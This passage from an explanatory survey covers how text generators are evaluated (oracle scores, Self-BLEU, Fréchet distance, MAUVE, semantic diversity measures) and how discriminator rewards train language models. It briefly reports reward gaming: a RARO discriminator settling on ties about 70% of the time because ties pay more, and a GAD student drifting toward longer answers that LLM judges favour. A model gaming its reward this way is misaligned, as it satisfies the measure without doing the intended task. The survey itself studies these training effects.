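Lower scores are better, and the metric favours generators with low entropy. Suppose the oracle produces "It is raining" 60% of the time and "The train is late" 40% of the time. A generator that matches it exactly scores 0.67, while one that produces only "It is raining" gets a better score of 0.51.

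Caccia and Larochelle showed how easy it is to exploit this with a likelihood-trained model. They lowered the model's temperature and compared the results with the scores reported in GAN papers.

| Generator | Oracle score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 6.91 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
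| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The model gets the best score in the table at a temperature of 0.001, where it repeats a single sequence. Human ratings can be just as misleading. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly, 2018) points out that raters usually read one sentence at a time, so they cannot notice that a generator keeps writing the same few sentences.

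### Measures based on repeated words

Two common measures of variety look for repeated words and phrases. Distinct-$n$ is the number of different $n$-word sequences in a collection of texts, divided by the total number of such sequences. Self-BLEU averages the BLEU score of each text $y_i$ against the other generated texts:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}(y_i, \{y_j : j \neq i\})$$

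Variety raises distinct-$n$ and lowers Self-BLEU. The table applies both to three tiny collections of restaurant reviews, counting single words only.

| Reviews | Complaints | Distinct-1 | Self-BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the soup was cold", three times | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| "the soup was cold", "the waiter was rude", "the music was loud" | 3 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| "the soup was cold", "our broth arrived chilled", "my bisque came lukewarm" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

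Both measures detect the exact repetition in the first collection. But they rate the third as the most varied because they count synonyms as variety, even when all the reviews make the same complaint. They also count it as repetition when reviews in the second collection share the words "the" and "was".

Semeniuta and colleagues found the same problem with real text. They took sentences from a corpus with topic labels and built collections that covered fewer and fewer topics, to imitate a generator that leaves topics out. Neither BLEU nor Self-BLEU detected the missing topics.

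Distinct-$n$ falls as a collection grows, because new texts reuse old words, and Self-BLEU tends to rise, because each text has more references to match. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) corrects Distinct-$n$ for collection size by dividing the number of different sequences by the number that the same total of random draws would produce. Self-BLEU scores from different papers may not be comparable, because papers compute them in different ways. Semeniuta and colleagues, for example, compare two separate samples from the generator.

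### Measures that use real text

A measure can detect missing topics only if it compares generated text with real text. The reverse language-model score does this by training a new language model on the generator's output and testing how well it predicts real text. If the generator never writes about football, the new model will predict football reports badly. In tests by Semeniuta and colleagues, this score responded to missing topics, missing words and swapped words. However, every generator needs its own new model, and the result depends on that model's design. The ordinary language-model score, which measures only quality, uses a model trained on real text to score the generated text.

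The Fréchet embedding distance, the main measure of ScratchGAN's quality, is much cheaper. It compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of sentence features for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) text:

$$\|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature is −1 for "It is raining" and 1 for "The train is late", and real text consists of these two sentences in equal numbers, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A generator that writes only one of the sentences has a mean of −1 or 1 and a standard deviation of 0, so its distance is 2. But a generator that writes neither sentence can have a distance of 0 if its features have the same mean and standard deviation as those of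 real text.

The Fréchet distance rose sharply when Semeniuta and colleagues removed topics, but it changed less than BLEU when they swapped words. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues found that the distance was also sensitive to sentence length, so they compared only generators whose sentence lengths matched those of real text.

MAUVE, a later measure, sorts real and generated texts into clusters by their features and compares the share of each source that falls in each cluster. It mixes the two sets of shares in many proportions, computes the KL divergence from each set to each mixture, and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the shares are identical. If a generator drops a topic, some clusters contain real text but little generated text, and the score falls. The score does not capture repetition within a cluster, because this leaves the shares unchanged, and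 a low score does not show whether the problem is poor writing or lack of variety.

A generator that memorised its training sentences and sampled them evenly would get excellent scores on all these comparisons with real text. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues therefore also looked for long matches with the training data. ScratchGAN's samples were less likely to contain a match of five or more words than samples from a likelihood-trained model or real sentences outside the training set.

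### Lucky seeds and conflicting scores

Most early papers reported only their best run. To see how much this mattered, Semeniuta and colleagues tried up to 100 random combinations of settings for each system on a corpus of 600,000 short sentences, then retrained each system seven times with its best combination. The GANs' results varied much more than those of likelihood training, and their best results usually came from a lucky random seed.

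The table gives averages over the seven runs. Higher is better for BLEU and the human rating (out of 5), and lower is better for the other measures.

| System | BLEU-4 | Self-BLEU-4 | Fréchet distance | Reverse language-model score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.204 | 0.210 | 0.273 | 80.3 | 3.37 |
| SeqGAN, one reward per sentence | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.316 | 94.6 | 3.49 |
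| SeqGAN, rollouts | 0.213 | 0.217 | 0.348 | 106.6 | 2.78 |
| LeakGAN, simplified | 0.210 | 0.230 | 0.352 | 99.5 | 3.22 |
| Wasserstein GAN, recurrent generator | 0.197 | 0.340 | 1.464 | 2,273 | 1.40 |

Three of the four GANs beat likelihood training on BLEU, and the Wasserstein GAN came close, although one of its sentences was "a little girl is wearing dogss". Likelihood training scored best on both the Fréchet distance and the reverse language-model score.

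The simplest SeqGAN had the highest human rating, but its lead of 0.12 was smaller than the variation between its own runs. Its worse reverse score suggests that any gain in quality came with a loss of coverage. Semeniuta and colleagues concluded that there was no convincing difference between this SeqGAN and likelihood training, and that no other GAN was convincingly better than likelihood training. They also found no consistent benefit from giving the generator the discriminator's features, the main idea behind LeakGAN.

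### Scoring GANs as language models

A generator that has dropped part of the data should give that part a low probability. *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (Tevet, Habib and colleagues, 2018) tested this on Wikipedia text using bits per character, the average of $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability the generator gives to the next character of real text.

SeqGAN computes next-token probabilities as it generates text, but the recurrent GAN of Press and colleagues starts from random noise and does not provide them directly. To estimate them, Tevet and colleagues gave the generator the real text so far, sampled its next character 2,000 times and averaged the results.

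| Model | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Best language model at the time | 1.19 |
| SeqGAN after likelihood pretraining | 1.85 |
| SeqGAN after adversarial training | 1.99 |
| Recurrent GAN, estimated | 3.31 |
| Random guessing | 4.75 |

Adversarial training made SeqGAN worse at predicting real text, and its score kept getting worse as training continued. The increase of 0.14 bits per character adds up to 14 bits over 100 characters, which makes a typical passage of that length about 16,000 times less probable to the model.

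Like perplexity, this test favours likelihood training. It also gives the model real text at every step, so it doesn't measure whether a GAN is better at continuing after its own mistakes, which was the original reason for training one. The result is better evidence that SeqGAN lost coverage than that it produced worse sentences.

### The temperature sweep

When one generator writes better sentences and another writes more varied ones, a single quality score and variety score for each are not enough to tell which is better, because changing the temperature might put either generator ahead on both. Caccia and Larochelle therefore sampled from each generator at many temperatures and plotted quality against variety. One generator is clearly better if its samples have higher quality at every level of variety.

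To give GANs the best possible chance, they also built a system based on SeqGAN in which they could switch later improvements on or off, including LeakGAN's shared features, rewards for each token, a learned baseline, an entropy bonus and alternating likelihood updates. They ran 300 trials with different combinations for each dataset. The likelihood-trained model used the same code without adversarial training and got only a sixth as many trials.

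The resulting GAN outperformed the official versions of SeqGAN and LeakGAN, but likelihood training beat it at every level of variety, on both synthetic data and news. The language-model and reverse language-model scores led to the same conclusion as BLEU and Self-BLEU. Only cooperative training, a related method that avoids policy gradients, matched likelihood training on synthetic data, but it did worse than likelihood training on news.

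The next table compares a likelihood-trained model at a temperature of 0.8 with published GAN results on news sentences.

| Source | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real sentences | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

LeakGAN had the best BLEU score of the GANs, but the likelihood-trained model scored higher with less repetition. TextGAN's Self-BLEU of 0.96 indicates almost complete collapse.

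Caccia and Larochelle also tracked the generator's entropy during training. It dropped sharply as soon as adversarial updates replaced likelihood training, and the negative log-likelihood of held-out text jumped. Adversarial training had much the same effect as lowering the temperature. In the sweep, lowering the temperature of a likelihood-trained model improved quality as much as adversarial training did and reduced variety less.

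Raising the temperature during adversarial training is unlikely to prevent this loss of variety. Guo and colleagues suggested it as a way to make LeakGAN's samples more varied, but Caccia and Larochelle argue that it does the opposite, because the generator can adapt by making its probabilities more extreme. Sampling at a normal temperature afterwards produces less varied text.

The main result against this verdict comes from ScratchGAN, which was trained without likelihood pretraining. When de Masson d'Autume and colleagues repeated the temperature sweep using the Fréchet distance, ScratchGAN did slightly better than likelihood training. When they used language-model scores, likelihood training produced more varied samples. They concluded that ScratchGAN's samples were slightly better in overall meaning but somewhat less correct locally.

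Language-model scores may favour generators trained as language models, and the Fréchet distance may favour ScratchGAN, because De Masson d'Autume and colleagues used it to select their best versions of the model. ScratchGAN's small lead on the Fréchet distance does not outweigh its ungrammatical samples and much higher perplexity.

### Measuring variety of meaning

Recent benchmarks usually give a model the same open-ended request many times and compare the answers. To compare meaning as well as wording, most turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers from a pretrained network, and compute the cosine similarity of every pair.

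The Vendi score turns these similarities into an effective number of different answers. As *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) defines it, the score for $K$ answers is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by $K$. It is 1 if all the answers are identical and $K$ if they are completely unrelated. For three answers, two of them identical and the third unrelated, it is 1.89.

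Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, group equivalent answers and count the groups, which would give 2 in this example. They found that 20 leading models gave much less varied answers than human writers, and that larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) similarly reports a correlation of −0.59 between the variety of models' answers and their scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

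*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures on collections of texts, varying the number of topics, how evenly the texts were spread across them, or how different the topics were. Several measures beat the most common one, the average distance between pairs of embeddings, on all three, and a measure called graph entropy did best overall. One weakness of the average distance is that it barely rises when topics are added to a collection that already has many. If texts on the same topic are 0 apart and texts on different topics are 1 apart, ten equally common topics give an average of about 0.9, and fifty give 0.98.

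### How varied are current models?

The best-known evidence of sameness comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 70 language models. It collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. For the 25 models it reports in detail, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto, word for word, for a page about success.

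Two answers can have a similarity of 0.8 and still express different ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more similar than this baseline. But without human answers for comparison, nobody could tell how much of the extra similarity was unusual. When the original study asked models for a metaphor about time, 90% of the answers compared it to a river, which is also a very old human metaphor.

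*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 open models with humans in 13 languages, using 390 requests that had each been answered by about three people.

| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same model, sampled repeatedly | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

Comparing different models with different people is fairer than comparing one model with several people, and the models were still more alike than the people in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque. The gap between a single model and people also appeared in a measure based only on overlapping four-character sequences, so it does not depend on the embeddings.

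Incoherent strings of characters can look varied, as they did when some very small models wrote in Japanese and Basque. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, therefore removed unacceptable answers before measuring variety. They compared six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with teaching materials written by people. The models' mathematics problems had Self-BLEU scores 73% to 136% higher than the human ones, and their comments on essays had scores 45% to 98% higher.

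The newest models also produce less varied work than people in at least one other kind of creative work, user interface design. *Design Creativity Bench* (2026) gives equal weight to how well designs suit the request and how varied they are. GPT-6 Astra met 99.1% of the suitability criteria, slightly more than the human designs did, but scored 65.5 overall, compared with 92.3 for people.

### Different words, same idea

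Varied wording can hide a repeated theme. A model makes a new random choice at every word, so it can express the same idea in many different ways. Bou and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in which 125 of 128 generated abstracts had the same theme but different wording.

Names, numbers and quotations can also make texts look more varied than they are. Tan and colleagues compared models' comments on students' essays with teachers' comments. The embedding similarity of the models' comments was 27% to 50% higher, meaning they were less varied. When quotations from the essays and suggested rewordings were replaced with placeholders, it was 48% to 59% higher, so part of the models' apparent variety had come from the essays they quoted.

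Embeddings share this weakness to some extent, because they respond to style and vocabulary as well as meaning. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors in several ways, for example by telling them to write as a poet who avoids clichés. This clearly increased variety as measured by embeddings. But when another language model labelled the main idea of each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

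Tan and colleagues avoided the problem by sorting teaching materials by the tasks students had to do. Purely mechanical corrections, such as fixing a spelling mistake, appeared in 48% of the teachers' comments and 73% of the models'. Prompts and further training meant to increase variety mostly changed the wording and left the range of tasks as narrow as before.

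## How much did language GANs depend on likelihood training?

Language GANs depended heavily on likelihood training. Nearly all of them started adversarial training from a generator pretrained with likelihood, and many continued to use likelihood updates after that. In most careful comparisons up to 2019, adversarial training improved the generator little or made it worse. Two later systems, ColdGANs and TextGAIL, improved modestly on their likelihood-trained starting points.

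### Pretraining, interleaving and mixing

Pretraining makes the generator more likely to write sentences worth rewarding. Even if $10^{40}$ of the roughly $10^{75}$ possible twenty-word sequences in the news vocabulary were good sentences, a generator that picked words at random would produce one only every $10^{35}$ attempts on average. Semeniuta and colleagues describe pretraining as the most common way around this problem.

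Interleaving continues likelihood training during the adversarial phase. In LeakGAN, Guo and colleagues ran one likelihood epoch after every 15 adversarial ones. They expected this to help the generator escape bad local optima, which should reduce mode collapse, and to keep the generator from moving too far from the likelihood solution. Interleaving was much more frequent in dialogue systems. Li and colleagues added a likelihood update on the human reply to every adversarial update. *DAL* (2019) did the same for another dialogue system because the generator otherwise collapsed easily. In some batches the discriminator was so much better than the generator that it recognised every generated reply.

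Li and colleagues point out that a likelihood update is the same as a policy-gradient update on human text with a constant reward of 1. They also suggest a variant in which the discriminator scores the human reply and the generator learns from it only if the score is above the baseline. The two versions are nearly identical when the discriminator is dominant, because human replies then score close to 1.

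MaliGAN mixes likelihood and adversarial training within a single sentence. Che and colleagues keep the first $N$ words of a real sentence and let the generator write the rest. The generator gets a likelihood update on the real words and an adversarial update on the words it wrote. On the Penn Treebank, where they removed sentences longer than 35 words, $N$ started at 30 and fell in steps of 5.

A long real prefix also makes the discriminator's task harder. In the earlier example, where common words make up 50% of real tokens and 60% of generated ones, the best discriminator is right about 72% of the time on 35 generated tokens but 59% on 5. The generator therefore trains against a weak discriminator at first and a stronger one as $N$ falls.

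However, mixing contributed little to MaliGAN's gain. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank was 138.2 for likelihood training, 125.3 for a basic version of MaliGAN without the prefix, and 123.8 for the full version. The full version also included other changes, so the prefix alone may account for less than the 1.5-point difference between the two versions. On poems with seven characters to a line, the likelihood-trained model overfitted and MaliGAN did not, so better regularisation of the baseline might have closed part of the gap.

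### Why likelihood training resists collapse

Likelihood training minimises forward KL, which grows without limit as the generator stops producing a kind of text that the data contain. In the language with two equally common sentences, let $u$ be the generator's share of "The train is late", with "It is raining" making up the rest. Then

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{1/2}{u} + \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{1/2}{1 - u} = -\frac{1}{2} \log\big(4u(1 - u)\big)$$

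The slope of the loss matters even more than its size. Let the generator control $u$ through a logit $z$, so that $u = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Likelihood training pushes $z$ upwards with strength $1/2 - u$. The policy gradient pushes it with strength

$$u(1 - u)\,(D_{\text{late}} - D_{\text{rain}})$$

where the two $D$s are the discriminator's scores for the sentences. The table assumes an ideal discriminator, which strongly favours the neglected sentence.

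| Share of "The train is late" | Forward KL | Push from likelihood training | Push from the policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.043 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 0.49 | 0.0064 |
| 0.1% | 2.76 | 0.499 | 0.00066 |

If half of the real texts are "The train is late" and the generator gradually stops producing that sentence, the likelihood push towards it approaches its maximum while the adversarial push approaches zero. This happens because likelihood training uses the real texts, half of which are still that sentence. Adversarial training uses generated batches, which rarely contain it once it has almost disappeared.

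Even occasional likelihood updates can prevent complete collapse. Suppose a fixed discriminator wrongly scores "It is raining" at 0.9 and "The train is late" at 0.1. Adversarial training alone would drive $u$, the generator's probability of writing "The train is late", to zero. With one likelihood update for every adversarial update of the same step size, the two kinds of update balance at $u = 32\%$. With one for every 15, they balance at $u = 4\%$, so the generator still writes the sentence, but far too rarely.

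Pretraining has no such lasting effect, because its likelihood updates stop when the adversarial phase begins. Li and colleagues' pretrained generator still deteriorated badly within hours when it trained on the discriminator's reward alone.

### Did pretraining do most of the work?

Likelihood pretraining probably accounted for most of the performance of the GANs modelled on SeqGAN. de Masson d'Autume and colleagues note that earlier systems ran few adversarial epochs after pretraining, often at a small learning rate. Semeniuta and colleagues found in their search over settings that adversarial training consistently hurt performance, and they suspected that the best GANs stayed close to the solution found by likelihood training. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues found support for this in their own 300 trials, where the best GANs had the smallest learning rates and considerable pretraining.

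That pattern alone has more than one explanation. Policy gradients are noisy, so a small learning rate could work best even if the average adversarial update improved the generator. Longer pretraining also gives any later method a better start. The suspicion is convincing because likelihood training alone did best in the temperature sweep, even though the GANs in the search could use interleaved likelihood updates.

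The product reviews that Gârbacea and colleagues collected provide similar evidence. One of the four systems they grouped as GAN-based was a SeqGAN generator trained only with likelihood. People easily recognised its reviews as machine-generated, as they did those of the three adversarially trained systems.

This evidence does not rule out using a discriminator to train a generator to write. ScratchGAN learned from randomly initialized weights, though its sentences were often ungrammatical. The evidence comes from small recurrent networks, weak discriminators and noisy updates, all of which later systems changed.

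### Sampling close to what the generator writes well

ColdGANs rely on pretraining even more than SeqGAN did. Scialom and colleagues argue that a pretrained generator's most probable texts are mostly good, but that ordinary sampling too often produces less probable ones. If the token probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at every step, a 20-token text avoids the least likely token only 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, compared with 64% at a temperature of 0.5. Samples drawn at low temperature contain fewer random mistakes, so the reward depends more on differences between plausible texts.

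The generator and discriminator have to train on the same kind of sample. A discriminator trained on samples drawn at a temperature of 1 classified near-greedy summaries as human-written. One trained on near-greedy summaries gave samples drawn at a temperature of 1 an average probability of 0.84 of being human-written, higher than the 0.79 it gave actual human-written summaries.

Simply lowering the temperature during training would achieve little, because the generator can adapt to it. Scialom and colleagues instead draw each text $x$ from a colder distribution $\hat{q}$ and correct for the difference with an importance weight:

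$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \hat{q}}\left[\frac{q(x)}{\hat{q}(x)} \, R(x) \, \nabla_\theta \log q(x)\right]$$

For a given reward, the average update is the same as with ordinary sampling. In the three-token example, choosing the most likely token multiplies the weight by 0.77, and choosing the least likely one multiplies it by 4.6. A rare text can therefore dominate a batch when it is sampled, so Scialom and colleagues cap the weight at 5 and add a correction that keeps the average right. Their reward is 1 if the discriminator classifies the text as human and 0 otherwise. This reward is useless unless some samples pass, so training needs a good starting point.

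The generator and discriminator were both T5-small, a pretrained network with 60 million weights, used after likelihood training on each task. The two tasks were writing a question to fit a passage and a given answer, and summarising news. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with a human one. In the last row, 90% of the samples come from nucleus sampling and the rest from sampling at a temperature of 0.2.

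| Training | Questions, BLEU-4 | Summaries, ROUGE-L | Summaries, BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 19.65 | 40.37 | 15.94 |
| GAN, temperature 1 | 18.84 | 36.42 | 13.23 |
| ColdGAN, temperature 0.2 | 20.23 | 40.74 | 16.04 |
| ColdGAN, mostly nucleus sampling | 20.55 | 40.61 | 16.86 |

Adversarial training with ordinary sampling made the pretrained model worse on every measure, but ColdGAN's cautious sampling gave small but stable gains. Over ten runs of the last ColdGAN version, the standard deviation of BLEU-4 was below 0.09. The gains were smaller for BART, a stronger model with 400 million weights. Its score for question generation rose from 22.68 to 23.05. Three professional English speakers rated BART's questions as more fluent after ColdGAN training (4.36 out of 5, against 3.80), but slightly less answerable (4.01 against 4.11).

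These two tasks hardly test variety, because a system only has to give one good answer per input. When generating news sentences without any input, ColdGANs beat likelihood training on BLEU and Self-BLEU across the whole range of temperatures, although neither measure detects missing topics.

### Human examples in the generator's batches

*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2021) combined a pretrained generator with several other restraints. The generator was GPT-2 with 117 million weights, and the discriminator was RoBERTa, a pretrained classifier of similar size. After a likelihood warm-up, human texts made up 30% of the generator's batches at first, and this share then fell steadily. Each human text received a constant reward of 2, so including these texts was much like mixing likelihood updates into the adversarial training.

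TextGAIL's discriminator compares a generated text with a real one for the same prompt. The generator learns through PPO, which compares its current probability for a text with its probability when it sampled that text. If $r$ is the ratio of the two and $A$ the advantage, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(rA, \; \text{clip}(r, 1 - \epsilon, 1 + \epsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a well-rewarded text contributes no further gradient once its probability has risen by 20%, so a lucky sample cannot come to dominate the generator's output in one round. Wu and colleagues write that clipping keeps the generator near the pretrained model, but it limits only the change per round, and many small changes can add up. The KL penalty used in later work instead measures the distance from a fixed model.

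TextGAIL was tested on image captions, news sentences, sentences that had to include given words, and story endings. For the last two tasks, the table compares it with a GPT-2 model that had only likelihood training. All figures are percentages. For the automatic measures, both models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable text. The raters compared texts generated with nucleus sampling.

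| Measure | Given words, likelihood | Given words, TextGAIL | Story endings, likelihood | Story endings, TextGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 15.74 | 16.21 | 7.44 | 7.77 |
| Distinct-2 | 8.66 | 10.00 | 41.05 | 46.83 |
| Repeated word pairs within a text | 65.85 | 60.78 | 76.92 | 74.71 |
| Preferred by raters | 34.6 | 59.6 | 23.4 | 60.5 |

With a prompt, TextGAIL improved both quality and variety, which lowering the temperature cannot do. On story endings, the improvements in BLEU-2 and repetition were only slightly larger than the variation between runs, but raters clearly preferred TextGAIL on both prompted tasks. Without a prompt, it had little advantage. It did better than likelihood training on captions in a temperature sweep, but raters had no significant preference, and on news the two methods performed similarly. Wu and colleagues suspect that the longer sentences in news led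 to worse rewards. A prompt also gives the discriminator something meaningful to check, such as whether an ending fits its story.

Removing one component at a time, on the task with given words, showed how much the system needed its restraints:

| Version | Perplexity | BLEU-2 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 14.85 | 16.23 | 9.50 |
| No PPO | 111.08 | diverged | diverged |
| No human examples | 132.63 | diverged | diverged |
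| Discriminator judges one text at a time | 17.26 | 13.72 | 8.40 |
| Discriminator without pretraining | 16.94 | 15.14 | 9.14 |

A pretrained generator was not enough to keep training stable, and SeqGAN's method also diverged when Wu and colleagues applied it to pretrained networks. The last two versions trained without diverging but had lower BLEU scores than likelihood training alone, so the gain in quality depended on a good discriminator. A separate test gave direct evidence that pretraining taught the discriminator something about meaning. The pretrained discriminator picked the sensible one of two story endings 79.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for likelihood-trained GPT-2 and 51.2% for a discriminator without pretraining.

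### What each anchor prevents

The methods differ in when they act and which failure they address.

| Anchor | Unbeatable discriminator at the start | Drift into nonsense | Loss of variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Helps | No lasting protection | No lasting protection |
| Interleaved likelihood updates or human examples | Little effect | Prevents | Limits |
| Real-text prefix | Helps | Helps while the prefix is long | Helps while the prefix is long |
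| Cold sampling | Little effect | Helps | No direct protection |
| Clipped updates | Little effect | Slows | Slows |

Pretraining helps only at the start, because a discriminator can still recognise most text from a fluent generator, especially long text. Unlike the discriminator's reward, human examples give the generator good text to learn from even when all its own samples are bad, which protects against nonsense.

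Cold sampling could make a loss of variety harder to reverse, since it makes rare texts rarer in the generator's batches. Importance weights correct for this on average, but only through texts that the generator samples. Clipping slows the recovery of a neglected text as well as its disappearance. Of these anchors, only likelihood updates on real text keep supplying examples that the generator has stopped producing.

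## Do discriminator rewards work with today's large language models?

Discriminator rewards can improve today's large language models. A generator that learned only from a discriminator's scores solved about as many short problems as one that learned from an exact correctness check. Results for longer texts are more mixed, and training on longer texts still tends to oscillate.

Most of the evidence comes from four systems: generative adversarial distillation (GAD), relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation (RARO), verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL) and reinforced adversarial learning (RAL). All four start from a pretrained generator, use a language model as the discriminator and train with GRPO or a close variant.

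| System | Training data | Discriminator's task | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD (Chi and colleagues) | A stronger model's answers | Score the stronger model's answer above the generator's | The score |
| RARO (Cai and colleagues) | Expert answers | Pick the expert's answer from a pair, or declare a tie | 1 if the discriminator picks the generator's answer, 0.6 for a tie |
| VARL (Damani and colleagues) | Example answers and a correctness check | Estimate the probability that an answer is one of the examples | That probability if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0 |
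| RAL (Bou and colleagues) | Reference answers | Estimate the probability that an answer is a reference | That probability |

### Imitating a stronger chat model

GAD trains a small student model to imitate a stronger teacher. Companies that sell access to their models usually reveal only the text, not the token probabilities, so the standard method is likelihood training on the teacher's answers. Chi and colleagues compared this method with GAD, using GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 user prompts.

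The discriminator in GAD begins as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a score. During a warm-up epoch, the student trains on the teacher's answers with a likelihood objective, and the discriminator learns to score those answers higher than the student's. Adversarial training then runs for two epochs.

GPT-4o then scored each model's answers to 500 held-out prompts against reference answers it had written. The teacher scored 51.7.

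| Student | Before training | Likelihood training | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD beat likelihood training by 0.5 to 1.6 points for every student. It also did better on three other sets of prompts. On one of them, likelihood training made all three Qwen students worse, while GAD improved them. The likelihood-trained student shared more short word sequences with the teacher despite its lower score, so it may have learned the teacher's phrasing more than its quality.

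Longer answers may explain part of GAD's lead, because language models used as judges often favour them. The 14B student's answers averaged 439 tokens after GAD, compared with 319 after likelihood training and 329 for the teacher. Chi and colleagues had to watch for length drift, and from each run they chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were of acceptable length. But human raters also preferred GAD, which won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every pairing.

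Ma and colleagues support the result using different judges. When they used their pool of earlier answers, students trained on the same teacher answers scored 1.7 to 5.3 points higher than before training.

Warming up both networks helped. The 7B student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.7 without its own warm-up, and to 49.0 without the discriminator's, slightly below the score from likelihood training alone. Chi and colleagues explain that an unprepared student is too easy to recognise, while an unprepared discriminator gives too little information. The student that skipped its warm-up still beat the likelihood-trained one, so adversarial training did not depend on likelihood training on the teacher's answers, although the student was already a capable chat model.

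### Learning to reason from answers alone

RARO and RAL train models to reason when the data contain only final answers. Likelihood training fits this setting poorly because the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and that sum is intractable.

Cai and colleagues show that a learned reward offers a way around the problem. Suppose a generator maximises a reward $r_\phi$ minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best such generator gives answer $a$ a probability of

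$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a) \, e^{r_\phi(a)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward's weights $\phi$ can then be adjusted to make expert answers more likely under $\pi^*$. The gradient for doing so is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{expert}}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^*}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a)]\Big)$$

This gradient raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of the generator's own answers, much as training a discriminator does. In practice, training uses the current generator in place of the best one, so the link to likelihood is only approximate.

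In RARO, the same model acts as generator and discriminator, and reasons before answering in both roles. On the mathematical tasks, the discriminator receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for a wrong pick. Declaring a tie has a higher expected reward whenever the discriminator's chance of picking correctly is below 55%. In one run, the share of ties among its verdicts settled at about 70%.

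The table gives accuracy on two tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems.

| Task and model size | Likelihood training | RARO | Exact correctness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
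| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO came within 3.3 points of the exact check on Countdown but trailed it by 6.7 to 9.6 points on DeepMath. This is likely because checking a Countdown answer takes only a little arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem again.

The discriminator also remains useful after training. Using it to pick the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament raised the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%.

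RAL uses a separate discriminator, which reads the question and the final answer but not the reasoning. It outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one, and the probability of A is the reward. Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers, a programming version of Countdown called Countdown-Code, and working out a molecule's chemical formula from a text description of its structure. The generators had 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion weights respectively.

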